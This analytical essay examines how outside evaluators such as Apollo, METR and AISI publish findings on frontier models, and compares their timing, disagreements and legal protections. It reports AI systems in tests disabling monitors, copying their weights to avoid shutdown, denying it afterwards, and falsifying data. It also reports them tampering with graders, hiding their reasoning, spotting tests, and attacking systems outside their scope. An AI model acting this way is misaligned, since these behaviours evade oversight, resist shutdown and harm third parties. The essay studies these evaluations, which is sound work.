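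In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had funded the project and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch disclosed the funding only on 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the arrangement until around that date, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for openness, especially towards the mathematicians who had written the problems. The contract delayed disclosure of a fact that people needed to judge OpenAI's score, though it did not suppress any test result.

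Epoch later showed some independence from OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. Two days after OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, Epoch reported that the public version had solved only about 10% of the problems, less than half of OpenAI's own figure. Epoch suggested innocent reasons for the gap, such as that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Epoch could easily publish its result because it was testing a product that anyone could use.

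Some developers did not say who had tested their models. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro describes, but does not name, paid testers from universities, civil society and commercial firms who could turn the safety filters down or off. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to identify them, though it named one later that year. A developer may have a good reason to hide an evaluator's name before a launch, because the name could reveal that a new model is coming. That reason is much weaker after the launch, and nobody can ask anonymous testers whether the developer summarised their work fairly.

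### Apollo on o1 and Claude Opus 4

OpenAI's system card for o1, released on 5 December 2024, contained an early published warning about deception. Apollo Research had given the model a goal and placed it in simulated workplaces where it found information that conflicted with that goal. When o1 was led to expect it would be shut down for pursuing the goal, it tried to disable a monitoring system in 5% of runs. In 2% of the runs in which it found a plan to replace it, o1 tried to copy what it took to be its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When Apollo questioned the model afterwards, it usually denied having done anything.

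Apollo concluded that o1 could carry out basic scheming. It thought a catastrophe was unlikely because o1 was not very good at acting on its own, but said it had not designed its tests to assess that risk. OpenAI rated o1 as "medium" risk overall and released it. Apollo's finding added a reservation without contradicting OpenAI, and there is no sign that it delayed the launch. At about the same time, Apollo published a longer paper that showed similar behaviour in models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Covering several developers probably made it easier to publish an unflattering result about one of them.

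Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company reported in the model's system card that Apollo had tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. In Apollo's tests, the snapshot fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. This is the clearest published case of an evaluator advising a developer not to release a model.

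Anthropic did not dispute the finding. It said its own staff had seen similar behaviour, that the snapshot was too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that the company had accidentally left out a training dataset meant to prevent this. It believed later training had largely fixed the problem. The released model was therefore different from the one Apollo had rejected, but Apollo's advice may not have prompted the change, since Anthropic already knew of the fault.

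Anthropic deserves credit for choosing to print the advice. But the advice concerned a version it never sold, so Anthropic could publish it without admitting that it had overruled an evaluator. The card contained no verdict from Apollo on the finished model, so readers had only Anthropic's word that Apollo's objection no longer applied. The card would have been much more informative if Apollo had run the same tests on the finished model and Anthropic had printed both results.

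### METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models

METR published its evaluation of o3 on the day OpenAI released the model. It estimated that o3 could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. It also found that o3 tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of attempts, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work. METR said it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple supporting software, so o3 might be more capable than the results showed. It added that tests of this kind would not catch a model that was deliberately hiding its abilities.

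The Future of Life Institute later asked OpenAI for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before release, and OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" over the next option, "more than three weeks". OpenAI judged that o3 fell below its "High" risk threshold in every category it tracked. METR's remarks did not contradict that judgment, but they limited how much METR's tests could support it.

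METR received more information for GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, including answers to its checklist of statements about the model. This may have been a response to its complaints, though neither side has said so. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max restated its main conclusion that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or through "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR agreed with OpenAI that both models were below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

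METR also broadly agreed with OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had trouble measuring the model's time horizon. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, because a company that notices clumsy misconduct would probably also notice a more systematic effort to gain power or deceive. It also credited OpenAI with monitoring the model widely and with not training it against its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning.

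METR qualified this reassurance by saying that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because training could have taught them to escape detection. It said a traditional pre-release test could never rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Within three months, OpenAI released a model for which this question mattered a great deal.

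### Apollo, AISI and Irregular on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI called Astra better aligned than Sol in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. Part of the evidence came from a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI staff. OpenAI restored each conversation up to the last step, had each model produce that step again, and graded the results with an automated monitor. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading sensitive data, compared with 73 of Sol's.

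OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. Its written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour, and it was better at controlling the form of that reasoning. OpenAI tested this control with instructions such as alternating upper and lower case while reasoning. Among passages of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. This combination of fewer visible faults and weaker monitoring is close to what METR had said would make it more worried.

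Apollo had three days to test Astra, and it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read on only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra wrote that it was probably being tested in 41.1% or 50.6% of samples, depending on how long Apollo let it reason. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

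Suppose Astra wrote that it suspected a test in 41.1% of the 10,000 runs, and that all 17 falsifications happened in the other 5,890. The falsification rate in those runs would be about 0.3%, still far below Sol's 36%. If Astra wrote down its suspicion every time, the improvement would therefore look real. But Apollo was worried that a model that leaves more out of its written reasoning may also suspect a test without writing it down. No calculation based on the model's remarks can correct for that.

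OpenAI published Apollo's reservation about evidence that favoured OpenAI. It also tried a similar correction on its own simulation. After removing the tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion, it still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra, but this result has the same weakness as the calculation above. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to say more about the limits of its alignment tests, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It did not say whether Apollo had prompted the change, and it kept its conclusion that Astra was better aligned.

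The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so Astra could not harm anyone. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects unrelated to its task. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers, or made honest contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. When AISI's instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, this fell to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

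In Astra's favour, AISI found no case of it sabotaging AI safety research without prompting, and very few refusals to help with such research. AISI was unsure how much the attacks revealed about real situations, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. AISI noted that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting outside their limits, and said it was running further experiments.

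All of these results were in the system card on the day of release, so the launch did not hide AISI's main finding. But the passage on AISI's tests gave no rates for earlier models. AISI published those on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which described a higher rate of such attacks for Astra than for earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It doesn't explain why Astra's rate is so much higher than the 12% implied by the system card, so the two rates are best not read as a trend.

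AISI's comparison contradicted OpenAI's claim that Astra was stronger than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Sarah Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's launch announcement as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra went out of bounds more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be accurate, because the scenarios differed and a model may behave well in situations like those it met in training and badly in others. AISI had also switched off the filters that block harmful cyber activity in the public product. But a customer who read only the launch announcement would have had a much more favourable view of Astra's behaviour.

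Gooding's main complaint is that OpenAI's announcement left out the independent findings in its system card. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she writes for Socket, which sells protection against attacks on software projects, but anyone can check her point by reading the two documents. Her complaint suggests that evaluators should care where a developer publishes their findings, as well as whether it does. Specialists and journalists who look for a reservation deep in a long technical document will find it, but most customers will see only the announcement.

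OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical", the top level of its risk scale, for its ability to attack computer systems, and evaluators broadly agreed. Irregular, a commercial security firm, wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems. Gooding reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI reported that Astra had written a working exploit for a hardened operating system in its own tests. Irregular's evidence was somewhat less alarming than OpenAI's conclusion, which is unusual in the published record.

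The results of AISI's later cyber tests were closer to OpenAI's view. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while Sol never did. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that this does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

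AISI had published similar results on earlier models. It reported on GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model passed 71.4% of expert-level cyber tasks and completed a simulated 32-step intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts. An evaluator takes little risk in publishing such results if the developer has already announced that its model is dangerous in the same way.

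### Findings that led to changes

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It had tested an early variant with the external filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse a set of hazardous biology requests. The model rarely refused, although earlier models had usually done so under the same conditions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault weakened one of several layers of protection. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

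OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of that computer. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI model, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

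AISI spent several months from May 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access that a real attacker would not have, such as the reasoning of the models that monitor for abuse. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to AISI's findings. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and developing them triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary attacker.

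In all of these cases, the evaluator found a defect that engineers could repair without reconsidering the release. In the published record, no developer has said that it postponed or cancelled a release because an evaluator disputed the developer's overall conclusion. Apollo's advice on a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 comes closest, but Anthropic never planned to sell that snapshot. OpenAI released o1, o3 and Astra after evaluators expressed reservations, and it published those reservations.

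This pattern may mean that developers listen to evaluators about particular faults but overrule them on the larger question. Or the evaluators may have had no strong reason to oppose these releases, since METR mostly agreed with OpenAI and Apollo thought o1 too weak to cause a catastrophe. The record also overstates how smoothly developers and evaluators work together, because developers are usually happy to publicise a fault they have fixed, while a request they refused is much less likely to appear in either party's account.

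### How long readers waited

The table lists the main cases. Delays run from the model's release to the first publication of the finding.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Finding | Evaluator's position | Developer's conclusion | Published by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | ARC Evals | Early version could not replicate on its own | Agreed | Ineffective at replication | OpenAI, then ARC Evals | None |
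| GPT-4 | Nathan Labenz | Weak testing programme | Objected | Ready for release | Labenz | 8 months |
| o1, 5 December 2024 | Apollo | Schemed in some tests | Reservation | Medium risk | OpenAI and Apollo | None |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | Some cheating; short test may understate ability | Reservation | Below High | METR and OpenAI | None |
| o3 | Epoch AI | Solved about 10% of FrontierMath | Contradicted | About 25%, in an earlier test | Epoch AI | 2 days |
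| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Apollo | Early snapshot deceived at high rates | Advised against release | Largely fixed in the final version | Anthropic | None |
| ChatGPT Agent, 17 July 2025 | CAISI | Two security flaws | Reported a fault | Fixed | OpenAI | 57 days |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Risks from automated research and replication unlikely | Agreed | Below High for self-improvement | METR | None |
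| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | Low-risk step beyond GPT-5 | Agreed | Below High for self-improvement | METR | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | METR | No robust measurement; below Critical | Agreed, with a reservation | Below High for self-improvement | METR | Report dated 26 June |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo | Low misbehaviour was not substantial evidence | Reservation | Better aligned than Sol | OpenAI | None |
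| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Attacked out-of-scope targets in simulation | Contradicted on the comparison with Sol | Better than Sol at staying in scope | OpenAI; AISI added the comparison | None; 25 days for the comparison |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Broke into a new simulated network | Agreed | Critical for cyberattacks | AISI | 89 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | Early variant rarely refused hazardous requests | Reported a fault | Supplied a changed variant | SecureBio | 15 days |

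About half of these findings appeared on the day of release. METR also published its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, according to METR's list of publications. Same-day publication helps readers most, because that is when journalists write about a model and many customers decide whether to use it. But it requires the developer's cooperation, because the evaluator has to finish its work and clear its text before the launch.

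Epoch's is the clearest documented delay, because Besiroglu said the contract caused it. AISI's delay over Astra is partly explained by its ongoing experiments, which OpenAI mentioned in its system card on 3 September. Careful work on whether Astra had recognized the simulation could easily take 25 days. But AISI presumably had some results for earlier models by the time it finished its first round of tests, and a provisional comparison on launch day would have been more useful to customers than a precise one later. By 28 September, OpenAI had already added two smaller GPT-6 models to the system card.

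The cause of most of the other delays is unknown. SecureBio delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the launch, but published its findings on 2 December, so unfinished analysis cannot explain most of the wait. SecureBio may have needed time to remove hazardous details, OpenAI may have taken time to review the text, or the staff may have been busy. OpenAI described the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent on 12 September 2025, about two months after the July tests. Security researchers normally wait for a repair before they publish a flaw, but here the repair took one day. AISI published its own post about its work with developers the next day, 13 September, which suggests that the parties had coordinated their announcements.

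Government evaluators were fairly slow in the early joint tests. By AISI's dates, the British and American institutes published their evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release, and that of o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. Two governments had to agree on each text, which may fully explain the delays. METR published its details on gpt-oss on 23 October 2025, 79 days after OpenAI released the model, and gives no reason for the delay in its list of publications.

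A finding published long after a release was not necessarily held back. AISI published its results on the simulated network 89 days after Astra's launch, but it had only recently built that network and may have tested Astra on it long after the launch. If so, it probably published soon after testing. SecureBio gives the dates on which it gained access, reported its first findings and delivered its final report. If other evaluators did the same, readers could tell how long a finding had gone unpublished and whether the developer knew of it before the launch.

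## Disagreement in reviews of developers' risk reports and incidents

The most explicit published disagreements between an evaluator and a developer come from reviews of written arguments. A reviewer of a risk report asks for some of the non-public evidence behind the developer's argument and says whether it agrees with each claim. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all of Anthropic's reports. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research also reported on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and had to work out for themselves what had happened.

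### How METR grades an argument

For each major claim, METR judges whether the developer has presented its evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself believes the claim, based on this or any other evidence. METR can therefore accept a claim while finding the developer's case for it poor.

METR then grades each problem by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about one of the claims but does not change the conclusion. A critical issue would make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its first three reviews.

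The table shows METR's ratings of some of the claims in those reviews. The March and May 2026 ratings come from the later version of each review, which accounted for changes Anthropic had made or was expected to make.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Significant issue | Mostly agree |
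| October 2025 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4 is very low | Significant issue | Agree |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| March 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 acting against its developers' wishes is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research | Significant issues | Agree |
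| May 2026 | This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

METR accepted the overall conclusion every time and kept its doubts for the steps that led there.

### The pilot report, October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for requirements that its safety policy might later impose, and published it with an internal review and a review by METR.

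The report considered nine routes to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. METR agreed that Opus 4 added little risk by any of them. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal what it was doing on complex tasks, partly because it would have to plan the deception in its written reasoning. METR replied that concealing a bad goal might not be a complex task. A model could recognise a test and act on the goal "instinctually", without writing anything down. METR still thought this unlikely to cause serious sabotage, given Opus 4's capabilities.

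In answer to a question from METR, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning, which would have given the models little reason to leave bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR could check few of Anthropic's other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written replies, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but by the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power went into training Opus 4 than into earlier models.

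### Opus 4.6, March 2026

METR had two major objections to Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. First, METR argued that Anthropic's tests relied on artificial scenarios the model could probably recognise, so its good behaviour in them was weak evidence. Second, METR knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, METR had found 19 cheating attempts by Opus 4.6 while measuring its time horizon, compared with five by Opus 4.5, though METR had used different software and detection methods for the two models.

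METR's other objection was that Anthropic gave little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR recommended tests that could establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It also suggested that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%.

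Private answers sometimes reassured METR about the model but made it trust the research less. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6, when told to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, did so much better than earlier models. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors elsewhere in the report.

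Anthropic's revisions addressed two significant issues. Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model could acquire bad goals, although other stages of training might also produce them. It had also not clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR (2026) still recommends that readers use its review of the unrevised report, which gives an outsider's assessment of Anthropic's original argument.

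### The staff survey, May 2026

The same survey was the main evidence for the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed it could.

METR found that the employee survey could not support a conclusion of "very low" risk because its most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as 16 who each put it at 1%. METR proposed adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

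The wording may also have steered the answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was deciding whether to rule out, and the table with the crucial question described abilities "that we don't expect to see". Still, three participants first answered that a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up only with those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure but noted that an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey.

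One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR said the accurate result was 15 employees below 50% and one without a direct answer. It expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR also objected that it was not enough for Anthropic to rule out full automation of research, because a model could be dangerous without it. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

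METR's verdict was the harshest of the three. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If METR had reviewed the report on release day, it might well have published a plain disagreement.

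### What a quiet record can prove

METR's agreement in March also relied on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is stronger for some claims than for others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can automate research, and that if it can, there is a 90% chance that someone will report it within three months. If nobody does, the 20% should fall to about 2.4%. Suppose the reader also thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden dangerous goal, which would have a 20% chance of causing a visible incident within weeks. After those weeks pass without an incident, the 5% should fall only to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that public use was much better support for METR's agreement in May than for its agreement in March.

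The record may also show few problems because nobody has searched it thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found these in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. They revealed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, before METR's first review of that model.

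Anthropic says the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The incident happened in testing, so it does not contradict METR's remark about public use, but METR might have been less comfortable in March if it had known. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It had discovered a gap in its own search while preparing records for an outsider, who had not yet read anything.

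### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because of the recent run of incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, though Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". METR had also relied on the record of incidents in the spring, when it accepted Anthropic's conclusions despite weak arguments because nothing serious seemed to have gone wrong.

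The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which was METR's main concern in March.

METR's review of this section came out on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had also asked its own model, Claude Mythos 5, to review the section, and The Next Web reports that the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The outside reviewers therefore had less information than the model whose risks they were judging. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summed up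 METR's opinion of the August report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

METR had far more access for the 5 November review, on automated research, and its disagreement was more important. It accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." Such a threshold is meant to give notice before a danger becomes acute, so Anthropic could be right that the risk was low and still have missed the warning.

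The disagreement follows from METR's objection in May that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August report, though perhaps not because of METR's objection. In the report accompanying its November review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes its conclusion a little more persuasive.

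Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. thezvi quotes her as saying that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, he did not say whether he agreed about the threshold, but he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

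The review appeared 113 days after the date it assessed. If METR was right that the July models had crossed the threshold, the public learned of the early warning almost four months late. The May review had a similar problem, since by then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six days there over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers noticed gaps in the data, and that OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. The sources do not explain the gaps. OpenAI may have struggled to gather the records of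 a large and confusing incident, and the researchers praised the access it eventually gave them.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed and that they stood by their findings. METR gave a stronger assurance after testing OpenAI's models, saying that the company's review had not changed its conclusions or tone. A change of emphasis can matter as much as a cut if it moves an alarming finding from the first page to the tenth. METR published both versions of its reviews in March and May. Publishing both versions of this report, with confidential passages removed, would have let readers judge how much the emphasis had changed.

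The researchers also admitted that worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their worry was reasonable, since OpenAI could have investigated the attack alone and other companies were watching how it fared. But the same worry would apply after any serious incident, and it would be strongest when the findings were worst. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing it, but readers still can't tell which judgements it affected or how.

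METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026, a month before the report. Propensities are what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. According to METR's *Updates* page, the proposal covers the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer, the access it might need, and how the investigators should share their findings. Agreeing on these points before an incident would help, because it is much harder to bargain over transcripts or wording once the developer knows what the investigators may find. In the Hugging Face case, the researchers were still getting the records they needed on their last visit.

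After publication, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

### Why the disagreement is so explicit here

The format partly explains why these reviews include disagreement. A reviewer that must grade a list of claims has to write "uncertain" next to the ones it doubts, whereas an evaluator that tests a model can report a score and leave readers to compare it with the developer's conclusion. Much of the developer's argument is also public, so the reviewer can quote and criticize it without revealing confidential information. Anthropic also asked METR for public commentary, so criticism was part of METR's job.

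The disagreements also had fairly minor consequences for Anthropic. METR accepted Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk in each review, and the models covered by the first three were already on sale. Because METR agreed with the conclusions but found the arguments weak, Anthropic had problems to fix but no reason to withdraw a product. METR may have been cautious because it wanted to be invited back, but it may also have believed that the risk was low. Its stated reasons for agreeing are specific enough to take seriously, and Anthropic invited it back after the harsh review in May, with much greater access. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would do the same if METR reported a critical issue.

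Reviews of this kind also depend on the facts the developer supplies and on which parts of a report the reviewer covers. METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who read only the argument would probably have missed the gap too, because Anthropic itself did not know about it.

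Anthropic is unusual among developers in inviting METR to review its own risk reports. METR also assessed Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, but it wrote its own assessment rather than evaluating theirs. Its closest equivalent for OpenAI is an October 2025 post on its recommendations about the gpt-oss tests and how OpenAI followed them up. A developer that expects a poor review can decline to invite a reviewer, and the public would not see the refusal. Anthropic could also stop inviting METR without breaking a firm promise, because its policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

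## Legal duties and protections for evaluators who find a danger

The law can help an evaluator that finds a danger by requiring it to report the danger, which would override the contract, or by protecting it if it chooses to report. By December 2026 the American and European laws on frontier AI placed nearly all their reporting duties on developers, and the protections in the American laws were mainly for employees. An outside evaluator would often have to guess whether any of these laws covered it.

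### Why the exception for required disclosures seldom helps

Confidentiality agreements usually let a party disclose information when a law or court order requires it, as one of OpenAI's published clauses does. Under such a clause, an evaluator can report a danger without breaching its contract if a statute requires it to, but the exception does not apply if the statute only permits the report or requires somebody else to make it.

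California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office must also set up a way for members of the public to report one. An evaluator could presumably use this route but is not required to, so its NDA still applies.

Many findings would not count as incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but this excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior."

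The hypothetical checkpoint switched off its log in 40 of 100 trials. If the evaluator had designed those trials to provoke this, even the developer would have no duty to report it, though the developer might have to if the model had done it during an ordinary coding test. The exclusion is sensible, because otherwise every successful test for deception would have to be reported and developers would have a reason to commission fewer of them. But it also exempts much of the evidence that evaluators produce.

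A subpoena would trigger the exception, but an official would first need to know that there was something to ask about.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

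The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess these risks, but the law does not require the developer to use any. With each new model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It could probably comply by writing that an evaluator tested the model for three days, without giving the evaluator's opinion, unless that opinion was part of the results of the developer's own assessment.

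The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. These limits apply only to documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law. What it may cut from an evaluator's own report depends on the contract.

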